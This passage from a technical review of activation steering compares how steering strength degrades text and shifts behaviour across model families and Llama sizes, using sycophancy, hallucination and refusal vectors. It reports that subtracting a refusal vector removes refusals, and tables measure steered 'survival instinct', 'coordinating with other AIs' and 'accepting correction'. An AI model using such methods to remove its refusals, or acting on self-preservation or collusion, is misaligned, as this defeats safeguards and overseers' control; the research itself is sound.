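Differences between prompts can therefore affect both edges of the window. With ordinary addition, a prompt that starts at 0.1 needs a coefficient of 0.9 to reach position 1, the average refusal. The same coefficient moves a prompt that starts at 0.9 to 1.8, far beyond that average. If this damages the text, a single coefficient may be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. Setting the position separately for each prompt could create a window where a fixed coefficient has none.

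### Why strong steering destroys the text

Taimeskhanov and colleagues provide a mathematical account of the upper edge. In their simplified model, every token z has a score M(z), which is its average log-probability after texts that show the concept minus its average log-probability after texts that do not. Steering multiplies each token's original probability by a factor that depends on this score, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

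$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

With only two tokens, this is the logistic example again, because the log-odds change in proportion to α. With more tokens, steering also changes which words within the concept are likely. The rate of change is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\ln p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \overline{M}_\alpha$$

where the last term is the average score under the current probabilities. A token gains probability while its score is above this average. Steering keeps raising the average, which eventually overtakes every token except those with the highest score.

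Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the steering coefficient increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then declines. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower coefficients than tokens inside it. The highest-scoring target tokens keep becoming more likely, while the lowest-scoring tokens outside the concept keep becoming less likely.

This can ruin a sentence. For example, an invented vocabulary might have three tokens: "ecstatic" with a score of 2, "happy" with a score of 1, and "the" with a score of 0.

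| Coefficient | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% |

The combined probability of the two joyful words rises from 10% to over 99%, so a measure of the concept alone keeps improving. But by a coefficient of 5, necessary English words like "the" have almost disappeared, and "ecstatic" has replaced "happy", so the model repeats one word. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the probabilities of individual tokens rise and fall in the same way in real language models. The coefficient at which a token's probability peaks also depends on the prompt, which helps explain why one coefficient rarely suits every prompt.

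Another theorem shows what determines the rise in cross-entropy at small coefficients:

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(M)$$

where the variance covers the tokens likely to come next and is averaged over contexts. Doubling the vector's length doubles every score and quadruples the damage. Direction matters as well. A vector that scores ordinary words about equally does little harm, while an equally long one that also favors certain punctuation or another language does more. The theory therefore doesn't predict one upper edge for all vectors of the same length.

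Strong steering may also break the text by moving activations outside the range that the model learned to handle. Billa suggests this explanation for refusal in Llama 3.2 1B, where subtracting half of the refusal vector removed refusals, but subtracting twice the vector or more made the model repeat itself. Marshall and colleagues tested RWKV, a recurrent model rather than a transformer. Removing the refusal component made it write nonsense, but replacing the component with its average for compliant answers left the text coherent. Both interventions erased the original component, so the difference must have come from where the activation ended up.

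### Does relative strength set the upper edge?

The evidence suggests that the damage depends partly on the size of the push. If it depended only on size, every behavior steered at the same layer of a model would have its upper edge at the same relative strength, and windows would differ in width only because their lower edges differ.

A steering vector's length alone does not change behavior. Raj's steering vectors produced an average gain of 0.124, while random vectors of equal length produced 0.001. Raj also made vectors from the same examples after randomly swapping the positive and negative labels, and these vectors had average gains between −0.011 and 0.009 in the four models.

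The most demanding control used random vectors that disrupted predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vectors did. Their average gains were at most 0.014 in any model. So vectors that are about equally disruptive produce very different amounts of the behavior, depending on their direction. This supports the idea that the match between vector and behavior determines the lower edge of the usable range.

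Damage depends much more on size. Raj measured how much steering increased the models' loss when predicting Wikipedia text, at 56 operating points chosen under a 3-point capability budget. The increase had a rank correlation of 0.819 with η. Within individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.56 in Llama 2 7B to 0.91 in Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation between η and the drop in scores on GSM8K math problems was only 0.57 overall, but Raj used just 64 problems, so those scores are noisy.

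In Billa's data on 27 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, longer vectors tended to disrupt unrelated prompts more (rank correlation 0.96). Billa lists full details for ten of the concepts. If we assume that disruption grows with the square of vector length and use the concept "continent" as the reference, we can predict the disruption to within about a factor of two for eight of the other nine. The exception has a very short vector with almost no effect. Across the remaining nine concepts, including "continent", the gain per unit of length varies about sixfold.

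These results describe mild damage rather than collapse. Raj included only operating points that kept benchmark losses within a limit, and Billa measured the disruption without sweeping the coefficient. A better test would steer many behaviors at the same layer, increase η until the text breaks down, and compare the upper edge of each behavior's usable range with that of random vectors.

Raj's free-text results suggest that the upper edges would not all match. Llama 3.1 8B produced endless answers under negative refusal steering and five more under positive hallucination steering, but none under sycophancy steering in either direction. The other three models produced none. All of these coefficients had passed the same capability limit. Relative strength is therefore a reasonable first estimate of where text will fail, but some behaviors and steering directions can reach that point sooner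 than benchmark scores suggest.

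## Differences between model families of similar size

Two models of about the same size can need steering coefficients that differ by a factor of ten or more. Most of this gap comes from differences in the norm of the residual stream and in how the experimenter built the vector, so we can infer little from it about the width of either model's usable range. Smaller differences remain when strength is measured relative to this norm. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters still differ in which layer is best to steer, how much steering changes a behavior, and which ability fails first.

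### Gaps in raw coefficients

*Playing Devil's Advocate* compares Gemma 2 27B with Qwen3 32B, using steering vectors of length 1 at about the middle layer of each model. It tests coefficients of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 in each direction on Gemma, and coefficients ten times smaller on Qwen because Qwen's activation vectors are shorter. The critical personas worked best at 2,000 in Gemma and 200 in Qwen, the second-highest value tested on each model.

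Models of similar size often need very different steering strengths. Fan and colleagues needed coefficients over 20 times smaller for classifier vectors in Llama 3.2 3B than in Qwen3 1.7B or Gemma 2 2B. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* tests older steering methods at strengths taken from earlier work: 3 to 4 for Mistral 7B, 4 to 6 for Llama 3.1 8B, 13 to 16 for Qwen2.5 7B, and 20 to 23 for Falcon 7B.

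The ranking of families by coefficient size changes between these experiments. Gemma needed the larger coefficients in the sycophancy experiment. But *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods on Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma models, and Gemma needed the smallest coefficients for three of the methods.

### How the vector's construction changes the gap

Suppose two models are identical except that every activation in the second is k times as long. To keep the same relative strength η, the added vector must also be k times as long. The effect on the coefficient depends on how the experimenter built the vector:

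- A difference-in-means vector is already k times as long in the second model, so the coefficient stays the same.
- A vector rescaled to length 1 needs a coefficient k times as large.
- A classifier needs weights k times smaller to give the same scores on the longer activations. Its weight vector therefore needs a coefficient k² times as large.

By this argument, a residual stream 4.5 times as long is enough to produce a 20-fold gap for classifier vectors. This is only a rough guide, because the length of a classifier's weight vector also depends on training time and any penalty for large weights.

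The size of the coefficient is also a poor indicator of how often steering succeeds. With Fan and colleagues' classifier vectors, steering succeeded on an average of 18.4% of answers in Llama, 10.7% in Qwen and 23.2% in Gemma across all strengths tested. With difference-in-means vectors, the rates were 16.1% in Llama, 18.7% in Qwen and 22.2% in Gemma. Llama therefore looks easier to steer than Qwen with classifier vectors but harder with difference-in-means vectors.

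Ding and colleagues' results partly fit the scaling argument. They selected a CAA coefficient of 1 for Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 7B. For two methods based on principal components and one based on a classifier, they selected 20 for the Llama and Qwen models but 2 for Gemma. The CAA sweep included only four positive values, from 0.5 to 2, so it could have missed smaller differences between the models. Gemma's low value for the other methods is harder to explain without knowing the lengths of its steering vectors and residual stream activations.

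A selected coefficient may also work poorly. In Llama 2 7B, a principal-component vector with a coefficient of 20 lowered the average probability of the target answer on hallucination questions from 0.59 to 0.36, although steering was meant to raise it. Across all eight steering tasks, the same method lowered scores on RACE, a reading comprehension test, by about 20 points.

### What remains in relative units

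In Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment, steering worked best when the added vector was about half as long as a typical activation (η ≈ 0.5). This result comes from one sparse-autoencoder direction in Llama 3.1 8B, and even the best setting damaged the text. Liu and colleagues' coefficient for the same model works out to an η of about 0.29, and the moral-reasoning experiment used about 0.14 in both a Qwen and a Llama model. Half the activation length is therefore better treated as a rough upper guide than as a target for every vector.

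COBRAS, the method introduced in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, avoids the problem of length by rotating each activation without changing its length. Its strength setting, T, controls the size of the rotation. Scores on TruthfulQA peaked at a T of about 0.7 in Mistral 7B, 0.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.4 in Qwen2.5 7B. The largest value is 1.75 times the smallest, while the midpoints of the raw ranges for these models differ about fourfold. Qwen's scores also peaked at the lowest T, although its raw strengths are the highest. However, the raw strengths come from other methods, so the two sets of values differ in method as well as units.

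T can be converted roughly to η. For each token, the total turn is

$$\text{turn} = T \times s \times \theta_0$$

where θ₀ is the starting angle between the activation and the direction of the desired behavior, and s is a factor that shrinks the turn when the activation already leans that way. At a right angle, θ₀ is 90° and s is 0.5. The best settings then give turns of about 32° in Mistral, 27° in Llama and 18° in Qwen. Adding a perpendicular vector would produce the same turns at η = 0.61, 0.51 and 0.32.

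These values are close to Louapre's estimate, but real activations can be far from this simple case. A starting cosine of just 0.05 toward the desired behavior reduces s from 0.5 to 0.12, so the activation turns much less.

The best strength for truthfulness can also be far outside the range that preserves other abilities, so a peak on one test can't establish a family's usable range. In Llama 3.1 8B, COBRAS reduced accuracy on GSM8K math problems from 48.7% to 1.3% when it ran without the gate that weakens steering on unfamiliar prompts. CAA reduced it to 15.8%. On a helpfulness test, moderate values of T improved Llama's results, but Mistral's and Qwen2.5's results got worse as T increased.

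Xenos and colleagues provide a better comparison of how far steering can go within a quality limit. They used one set of relative strengths for all models and reported the best score within the limits on fluency and adherence described earlier. The table shows gains over the unsteered model on a 100-point scale. Their method, CCS, removes variation that the target concept shares with other concepts.

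| Test and vector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, CAA | 42.1 | 42.2 | 55.7 |
| Personality, CAA | 8.3 | 9.5 | 16.5 |
| Personality, CCS | 16.2 | 18.6 | 21.7 |

Llama and Qwen are almost equal on both tests with CAA, while Gemma gains more. On personality, Gemma's gain is twice Llama's with CAA but only about a third larger with CCS. Part of the apparent family difference may therefore come from CAA finding a cleaner direction in Gemma. A single best score does not measure how wide the usable range of steering strength is.

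### Sensitivity to random vectors

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Qwen was more sensitive to steering than Gemma even after the coefficients were rescaled. Ten random vectors lowered Gemma's log-odds of giving the sycophantic answer by an average of 0.15 (standard deviation 0.15) at a coefficient of 2,000, and lowered Qwen's by an average of 0.76 (standard deviation 0.91) at a coefficient of 200.

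Critical personas changed sycophancy more in Qwen than in Gemma, but their effects stood out less from those of random vectors. The personas' effects were 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average in Qwen, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma. Some of the change in Qwen could come from any disturbance of the same size, so the larger change alone does not show that Qwen is easier to steer.

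Qwen's higher rate of sycophancy without steering may explain part of this difference. Without steering, Qwen gave the sycophantic answer 84% of the time and Gemma about 60%. A disturbance that makes a model less certain moves its log-odds toward zero, and Qwen's started further from zero. The factor of ten is also a round number, so the random vectors may have had a higher η in Qwen.

The sign of the coefficient that works may also differ between model families. Vectors for the Scientist and Contrarian personas reduced sycophancy in both models, but with positive coefficients in Gemma and negative ones in Qwen. In Qwen, random vectors also lowered sycophancy on average at both 200 and −200, so the effect at negative coefficients might partly come from general disturbance of the model. Testing both signs in a new family is still worthwhile.

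### Effects of layer, task and method

Comparing model families at the same relative depth can put one of them at a disadvantage. Raj selected layers 35% to 52% of the way through Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5 7B. In a separate search, Ding and colleagues chose similar depths, layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layer 17 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B.

The same relative strength η can have very different effects at different layers. In another experiment, Raj steered one behavior at η = 0.20 and measured the change in the other six. The average size of this change across the four models was about 0.036 at 42% depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the six other depths tested. These figures measure side effects, not changes in the steered behavior.

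The ranking of families also depends on the task and the method. The table uses the main results that *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* reports for older methods. RepE takes its direction from the main pattern of variation in the activations, and SphericalSteer rotates activations without changing their length. The perplexity figures come from the toxicity test and are relative to the unsteered model.

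| Result | Falcon 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA gain with CAA, points | 8.8 | 26.3 | 18.0 | 2.9 |
| Reduction in toxicity with CAA | 70% | 19% | 30% | 39% |
| Perplexity ratio with CAA | 4.9 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| Perplexity ratio with RepE | 1.00 | 4.1 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Perplexity ratio with SphericalSteer | 1.40 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 3.1 |

With CAA, Mistral improves most on truthfulness but least on toxicity. Toxicity falls further and perplexity rises more at each step from Mistral to Llama, Qwen and Falcon. This suggests a simpler explanation than model family: the four models could have much the same trade-off between effect and damage, with Falcon steered more strongly than Mistral. Testing this would require a full sweep of steering strengths in each model.

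No model is fragile under every method. CAA does the most damage in Falcon, RepE in Mistral and SphericalSteer in Qwen. RepE even makes Mistral slightly more toxic and quadruples its perplexity. Whether one family tolerates less steering than another therefore depends on the method.

### Four models under one protocol

Raj used the same behaviors, selection rules and capability limits for all four models, which makes this the most controlled comparison of families. The average gain below is the mean change in the probability of the intended answer on new questions, across all nonzero settings selected under any of the three budgets. The last row shows how many of each model's 144 steered free-text answers had not ended after 4,096 tokens.

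| Result | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected layers, share of depth | 0.35–0.42 | 0.39–0.52 | 0.42–0.48 | 0.63–0.70 |
| Average gain | 0.168 | 0.088 | 0.163 | 0.081 |
| Benchmark that often sets the limit | HellaSwag | MMLU | HellaSwag | HellaSwag |
| Endless answers | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The gains in Llama 2 and Mistral are about twice those in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Family can't fully explain this difference, because the gap between the two Llama models' average gains is almost as large as the gap between any two models in the table. The two Llama models also have different limiting benchmarks, and only Llama 3.1 produced endless answers. A result from one generation of a family may not apply to the next, even at nearly the same size.

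In Ding and colleagues' data, steering also had smaller effects in Qwen2.5 than in Llama 2. With CAA at a coefficient of 1, the probability of the target answer on hallucination questions rose by 0.19 in Llama 2 7B and 0.06 in Qwen2.5 7B. On refusal questions, it rose by 0.12 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen. Without steering, Qwen's average probability was 0.46 on hallucination questions and 0.62 on refusal questions, so both averages could have risen further, although the model may have been nearly certain on individual questions.

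A window can be reliable even when the gain is small. Raj fixed each coefficient and then tested it on new questions. A setting passed if the behavior still moved in the intended direction and all three benchmarks stayed within the budget, both judged by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. With a 3-point budget, 40 of 55 nonzero settings passed. Qwen2.5 did best, with 12 of 14, and Mistral did worst, with 8 of 14.

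This gap could easily be due to chance. If the settings were independent and equally likely to survive in both models, a difference at least this large would occur about 20% of the time. The ranking also changes with the budget. With a budget of 1 point, Mistral kept 4 of its 5 nonzero settings, while Llama 2 kept none of its 3. These counts are too small to show that any of the four models has a more dependable window than the others.

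A study that checked only MMLU would often catch the first damage in Llama 3.1 but could miss it in the other three models, where damage often appears first on HellaSwag. The study would then overestimate the highest usable steering strength for those three models, making Llama 3.1 seem more fragile relative to them than it is.

Multiple-choice benchmarks don't detect some failures, such as Llama 3.1's endless answers and the Qwen2.5 models' switch to Chinese under emotion steering. A quality test designed around one family's typical failure could miss another's.

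### Evidence from 36 models

Four models are too few to show how much families vary in general. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The effectiveness of steering differed widely between models, with no improvement in many and worse performance in some.

The study tested three methods other than CAA: DoLa, which compares the model's final predictions with those from earlier layers, and function vectors and task vectors, which use activations from worked examples to make a model perform a task. It also did not hold model size constant across families. The study is good evidence that success in a few models does not guarantee success in others, but it can't show which families have wide or narrow CAA windows.

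## Llama models from 7B to 70B

Each generation of Llama comes in several sizes, so comparing models within a generation removes some of the differences in design and training that complicate comparisons between families. The published results still seem to conflict. One study concludes that steering becomes less effective as models grow, while another concludes that the larger model withstands it better. A third finds that a 70-billion-parameter model sometimes corrects itself while still being steered. These studies measured different things, and none of them found both the lowest and highest usable steering strengths in units that are comparable across model sizes.

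### Seven behaviors in two sizes of Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues introduced CAA in 2023 and tested it on Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 2 13B Chat. They used 50 two-option questions for each of seven behaviors and added the vector at layer 13 in both models. The table gives the average probability of the answer that matches the behavior at coefficients of −1, 0 and 1.

| Behavior | 7B, −1 | 7B, 0 | 7B, 1 | 13B, −1 | 13B, 0 | 13B, 1 |
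|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Accepting correction | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preference for short-term reward | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
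| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| **Average** | **0.34** | **0.61** | **0.77** | **0.42** | **0.51** | **0.68** |

Raising the steering strength from −1 to 1 increases the average by 0.44 in the 7B model and by 0.26 in the 13B model, about 40% less. Nearly all of the difference comes from negative steering, which lowers the average by 0.27 in the 7B model and 0.10 in the 13B model. Positive steering raises it by about 0.17 in both.

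Differences in the models' starting scores explain some, but not all, of the gap between the two sizes. Without steering, the 7B model's hallucination score was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the 13B model, but negative steering brought them down to nearly the same level (0.39 and 0.42). Preference for short-term reward follows the same pattern. For accepting correction, the two models start fairly close together but end far apart, at 0.20 and 0.45.

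The choice of layer may explain a little more. Steering worked best at layer 13 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. Panickssery and colleagues gave the vectors for all seven behaviors the same length within each model but did not match relative strength between the models, so a coefficient of 1 may be a weaker push in one model than in the other.

Panickssery and colleagues limited their coefficients because larger ones made the text worse, but they do not report the coefficient at which this began in either model. They tested the 13B model on MMLU at coefficients of −1 and 1, with the vector added at layer 14, and concluded that steering had no significant effect. The unsteered model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. Five of the 14 steered settings lowered this by more than 0.03, and the largest drop was 0.06, with negative hallucination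 steering. A strict limit on capability loss could therefore exclude some of these settings. The paper has no matching table for the 7B model.

Scores on two-option questions can also be poor predictors of written answers. In the 7B model, the probability of the refusing answer ranged from 0.42 to 0.89 under steering. In the same model's free text, the average refusal score on a ten-point scale was 4.60 at a steering strength of −1, 4.62 without steering and 4.62 at a strength of 1.

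### One refusal vector at one strength, up to 70B

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, extended the comparison to Llama 2 70B. They tested only refusal, again with two-option questions. In each model they added or subtracted the refusal vector at every layer, one layer at a time, and recorded the largest change in how often the model chose to refuse. They did not vary the coefficient.

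The largest change shrank as the models grew, and Ali and colleagues summarize this with a fitted curve:

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

Here x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect. The curve gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. About 92% of the decline happens between 7B and 13B. The effect falls by only 1 percentage point between 13B and 70B, which is less than the 2 points that a single answer adds to the score on a 50-question test like the one Panickssery and colleagues used.

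The curve has three adjustable numbers (0.081, 2.4 and 0.42), and the study has only three models. A curve of this form can pass exactly through almost any three values that fall steadily with size, so a good fit doesn't show that the shape is right. Testing the shape would take at least a fourth model. The formula also fails for small models, because at 2 billion parameters it gives a change of about 1.12 in the share of answers, which cannot change by more than 1.

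A bigger limitation is that measuring the effect at one strength does not locate either edge of the usable window. Suppose the experimenter wants refusal to change by 20 points. If the effect grows in proportion to the coefficient, the lower edge calculated from the fitted values would be about 1 in the 7B model and 2.5 in the 70B model. The upper edges below are invented.

| Case | Lower edge | Upper edge | Edge ratio R |
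|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 70B, text fails at the same coefficient | 2.5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 70B, text fails at 2.5 times the coefficient | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 70B, text fails at 4 times the coefficient | 2.5 | 12 | 4.8 |

All three versions of the 70B model respond equally weakly at a steering coefficient of 1. The first version's usable range is much narrower than the 7B model's, the second's is equally wide, and the third's is wider.

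Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models do more computation after the steered layer and so "drown out" the vector. A larger residual stream norm in the larger model would have the same effect, because the vector would be a smaller fraction of the stream. Wu and colleagues point out more generally that raw units can create an apparent decline with size as easily as an apparent rise. Increasing the coefficient in the 70B model until the vector is the same fraction of the residual stream as in the 7B model would help separate the two explanations. Ali and colleagues list scaling up the vector as a next step.

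They also found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering toward it at all three sizes. They attribute this to safety training, which has already pushed these chat models most of the way toward refusal and left more room in the other direction. The refusal scores from Panickssery and colleagues allow a rough check. In the 7B model, negative steering moved the probability about 2.1 times as far as positive steering, but only 1.3 times as far in log-odds. In the 13B model, it moved the probability about 2.8 times as far and the log-odds about 1.9 times as far. Limited room therefore accounts for part of the asymmetry, although these log-odds are calculated from averages, which could hide differences between questions.

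### A stretched curve in Llama 3

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3 70B Instruct toward personality traits, political bias and safety-related behaviors such as power seeking, at coefficients from −10 to 10. They first tested every layer at −1 and 1, and chose layer 15 for the 8B model and layer 29 for the 70B model. They then measured how often the models chose the answer that matched the behavior in two-option questions, and averaged the change over all the behaviors.

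In the 8B model, positive steering increased the behavior up to a coefficient of 2, then the score fell as the output turned to gibberish. In the 70B model, the behavior increased up to a coefficient of 6. The peaks were about equally high, and Hao and colleagues say the 70B curve looks like a horizontally scaled version of the 8B curve. They conclude that larger models are more resistant to damage from steering.

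A stretched curve is weak evidence that the larger model has a wider usable range. If the 70B curve is the 8B curve stretched by a factor of 3 along the strength axis, the lowest usable strength triples along with the strength at the peak. The 70B model then has a wider range in relative terms only if its text quality holds up to more than three times the strength at which the 8B model's text starts to degrade.

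A difference in units could produce such a stretch. In this invented example, both models respond to relative strength in the same way. The behavior changes enough at η = 0.15 and peaks at η = 0.30, and text quality is too low above η = 0.375. The only difference is that one unit of the coefficient adds three times as much relative strength in the 8B model.

| Model | η per unit of coefficient | Lower edge | Peak | Upper edge | Edge ratio R |
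|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.15 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 70B | 0.05 | 3 | 6 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

In this example, a coefficient of 5 is far above the 8B model's usable range, while the 70B model still writes normally. Someone comparing the two at that coefficient would call the 70B model more robust, although its usable range is no wider in relative terms.

Nobody has reported the lengths needed to tell whether this happened in Llama 3. A threefold difference is plausible, since the same ratio varied more than twofold across the Qwen3 models that Wu and colleagues studied. The two Llama layers are also 47% and 36% of the way through, and the residual stream's length usually grows quickly with depth. Hao and colleagues list the best ratio of the vector's length to the residual stream's length as a question for future work.

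### Text coherence on new questions

The stretched curve comes from two-option questions, so Hao and colleagues also tested written answers. They created 540 questions meant to resemble real requests, some offering a choice and some open-ended. Llama 3 70B graded the steered answers for behavior and coherence. As the coefficient moved away from zero, coherence fell much faster in the 8B model than in the 70B model.

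The 70B model stayed coherent over a wider range of coefficients, but this comparison uses raw coefficients too, so a difference in units could explain some or all of the gap. The 70B model was also the judge, and it might favor text that resembles its own. The most serious problem is that steering had no obvious effect on the behavior in either model on these questions.

Hao and colleagues found that the peak effect varied slightly less between behaviors in the 70B model, with a standard deviation of 9.47 percentage points, than in the 8B model, with 10.11. They give this as one more reason to consider the larger model robust, but with about ten behaviors, a difference this small could easily be chance. The standard deviation also measures how much the effect differs between behaviors rather than how much steering a model can take.

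Hao and colleagues also built vectors from a single pair of descriptions, such as one about maximizing control over decisions and one about deferring to humans. On the two-option questions, these vectors worked poorly in the 8B model, but positive steering moved the 70B model in the intended direction. If larger models yield cleaner vectors from the same material, their usable range could start at a lower relative strength. However, this evidence covers only one kind of vector in two models, and these vectors still worked less well than those averaged over many examples.

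### A larger loss on MMLU in the 70B model

Another result from the same study suggests the opposite. Hao and colleagues measured MMLU scores at a coefficient of 2, using vectors built from 1 to 89 examples. The table shows the average change from the unsteered model, in percent, for six of the ten sample sizes.

| Model | 1 example | 3 | 5 | 21 | 55 | 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −30.7 | −4.8 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
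| Llama 3 70B | −60.0 | −17.3 | −9.0 | −13.8 | −7.4 | −8.4 |

A negative number here must mean a loss, even though the original caption calls the numbers "degradation". The accompanying text describes less degradation with more examples, and it names 89 examples as best for the 8B model and 55 for the 70B model. The numbers at those sizes are the highest in their rows. If positive numbers were losses, a noisy vector from a single example would improve the 70B model's score by 60%.

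The 70B model did worse at all ten sample sizes. With five or more examples, the 8B model gained 2% to 4%, while the 70B model lost 7% to 14%. Noisy vectors are unlikely to be the main cause, because the 70B model's loss persisted as the number of examples grew.

This result counts against the claim of robustness and the idea that the models differ only in units. In the invented example above, a coefficient of 2 pushes the 70B model only a third as hard as it pushes the 8B model, so the 70B model should lose less. The models must also differ in some other way, such as how much the chosen layer matters for factual recall or how strongly the vectors overlap with the directions that MMLU questions depend on.

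It also changes which model seems to have the better usable range. If the largest acceptable loss on MMLU is 3 points, a coefficient of 2 would be acceptable in the 8B model, where the behavior peaks at that value. The same coefficient would be too strong for the 70B model, where the behavior keeps rising up to a coefficient of 6. Even if the percentages are relative to the unsteered score, a loss of 7.4% from a score of around 80% is still about 6 points. If the damage grows with the coefficient, the 70B model would exceed the 3-point limit well before the behavior peaks.

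Hao and colleagues used only 285 MMLU questions, so the gain in the 8B model amounts to about ten questions at most and could be noise. The loss in the 70B model amounts to about 20 questions and appears with every vector, though always on the same questions. The coherence and MMLU results give different upper edges because they measure different kinds of quality. Both can be right, since a model can write coherent text while recalling fewer facts.

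### Answers that restart under steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, describe another way a large model might resist steering. They asked five models to explain everyday tasks and simple mathematics while steering them toward an unrelated topic. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked about probability while being steered with a vector for body positions. It started to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The judge gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained an odd reference to optics, so the steering was still having some effect.

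The study counts an answer as resistant if the model explicitly starts over and its last attempt scores higher than its first. This happened in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers from Llama 3.3 70B, and in less than 1% of answers from each of the other models, which were Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B. Llama 3.3 70B started over in 7.4% of its steered answers, and about half of those answers improved. Without steering, no model started over in any of 7,892 answers.

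McKenzie and colleagues compared models at similar steering effects instead of using raw coefficients. For each steering direction in each model, they searched for the strength at which first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100. The 70B model was therefore about as far off topic as the smaller models when it began to recover. Most of the directions came from sparse autoencoders, but vectors built from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6% in the 70B model.

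McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of scale, architecture and training in this comparison. The 70B model belongs to a later Llama release than the 8B model, and its training may have differed in ways that encourage self-correction. The researchers also steered the 70B model at an earlier layer, 41% of the way through compared with 59% in the 8B model, which left more layers to correct the disturbance. They chose that layer partly because resistance was easier to interpret there.

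Much of the self-correction seems to come from the model reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered 70B model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it started over in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and these restarts improved the answer about 95% of the time. The model could therefore correct itself without detecting a steering vector. Steering the model on the same prompts lowered the restart rate to 2% to 3%, and the restarts then improved the answer about half the time.

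The effect of the model reading its own text only partly explains what follows a restart. In 447 resistant answers, the text after the correction scored 54.5 on relevance. When the researchers instead gave the steered model an equally long on-topic passage to continue, the continuation scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 without the passage. The wording of the correction might help the model more than ordinary on-topic text does, or other internal processes might contribute.

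### Does resistance raise the lower edge?

If some answers restart and return to the original topic, the experimenter needs stronger steering to keep a given share of answers on the new one. The effect is small when 3.8% of all answers return. To keep half of all answers on the new topic, steering must first move 53.8% of them there. If this share rises by 20 percentage points per unit of coefficient, the lower edge of the usable range rises by about 0.2.

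Prompt instructions can make resistance more important. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of resistant answers rose to 14.8%. The same calculation would raise the lower edge by about 0.7. Both figures are slight overestimates if the corrected answers keep traces of the steered topic, as the probability example did.

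The count may also miss some resistance, because it includes only answers in which the model writes that it is starting over. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to detect recoveries without such a statement, but it gave high scores to many answers that a human reader did not consider recoveries, so they did not use it for their main results.

Resistance is greatest at moderate steering strengths. In a separate sweep on Llama 3.3 70B, successful restarts were most common just below the strength at which first attempts averaged a score of 30 out of 100. Weaker steering gave the model less to correct, and stronger steering left it too incoherent to recover. If this also holds for useful behaviors, resistance would mostly affect the strengths experimenters want to use.

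Steering toward useful behaviors may not trigger restarts at all. McKenzie and colleagues chose topics unrelated to the question and left out abstract directions because models have trouble recognizing those as abnormal. A cheerful or cautious answer can still address the question, so there is no obvious mistake for the model to detect. The study did not test tone, refusal or sycophancy, so it does not measure the lower end of the usable range for any of them. The researchers adjusted the strength until all models reached the same first-attempt score, so the restart rates cannot show whether the 70B model needed stronger steering to reach that score.

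Restarts are a poor explanation for the weak steering of Llama 2 70B, although McKenzie and colleagues see a link between the two. Ali and colleagues scored the choice between two answers, so the model had no chance to write something, notice a mistake and start again.

### Combining the Llama results

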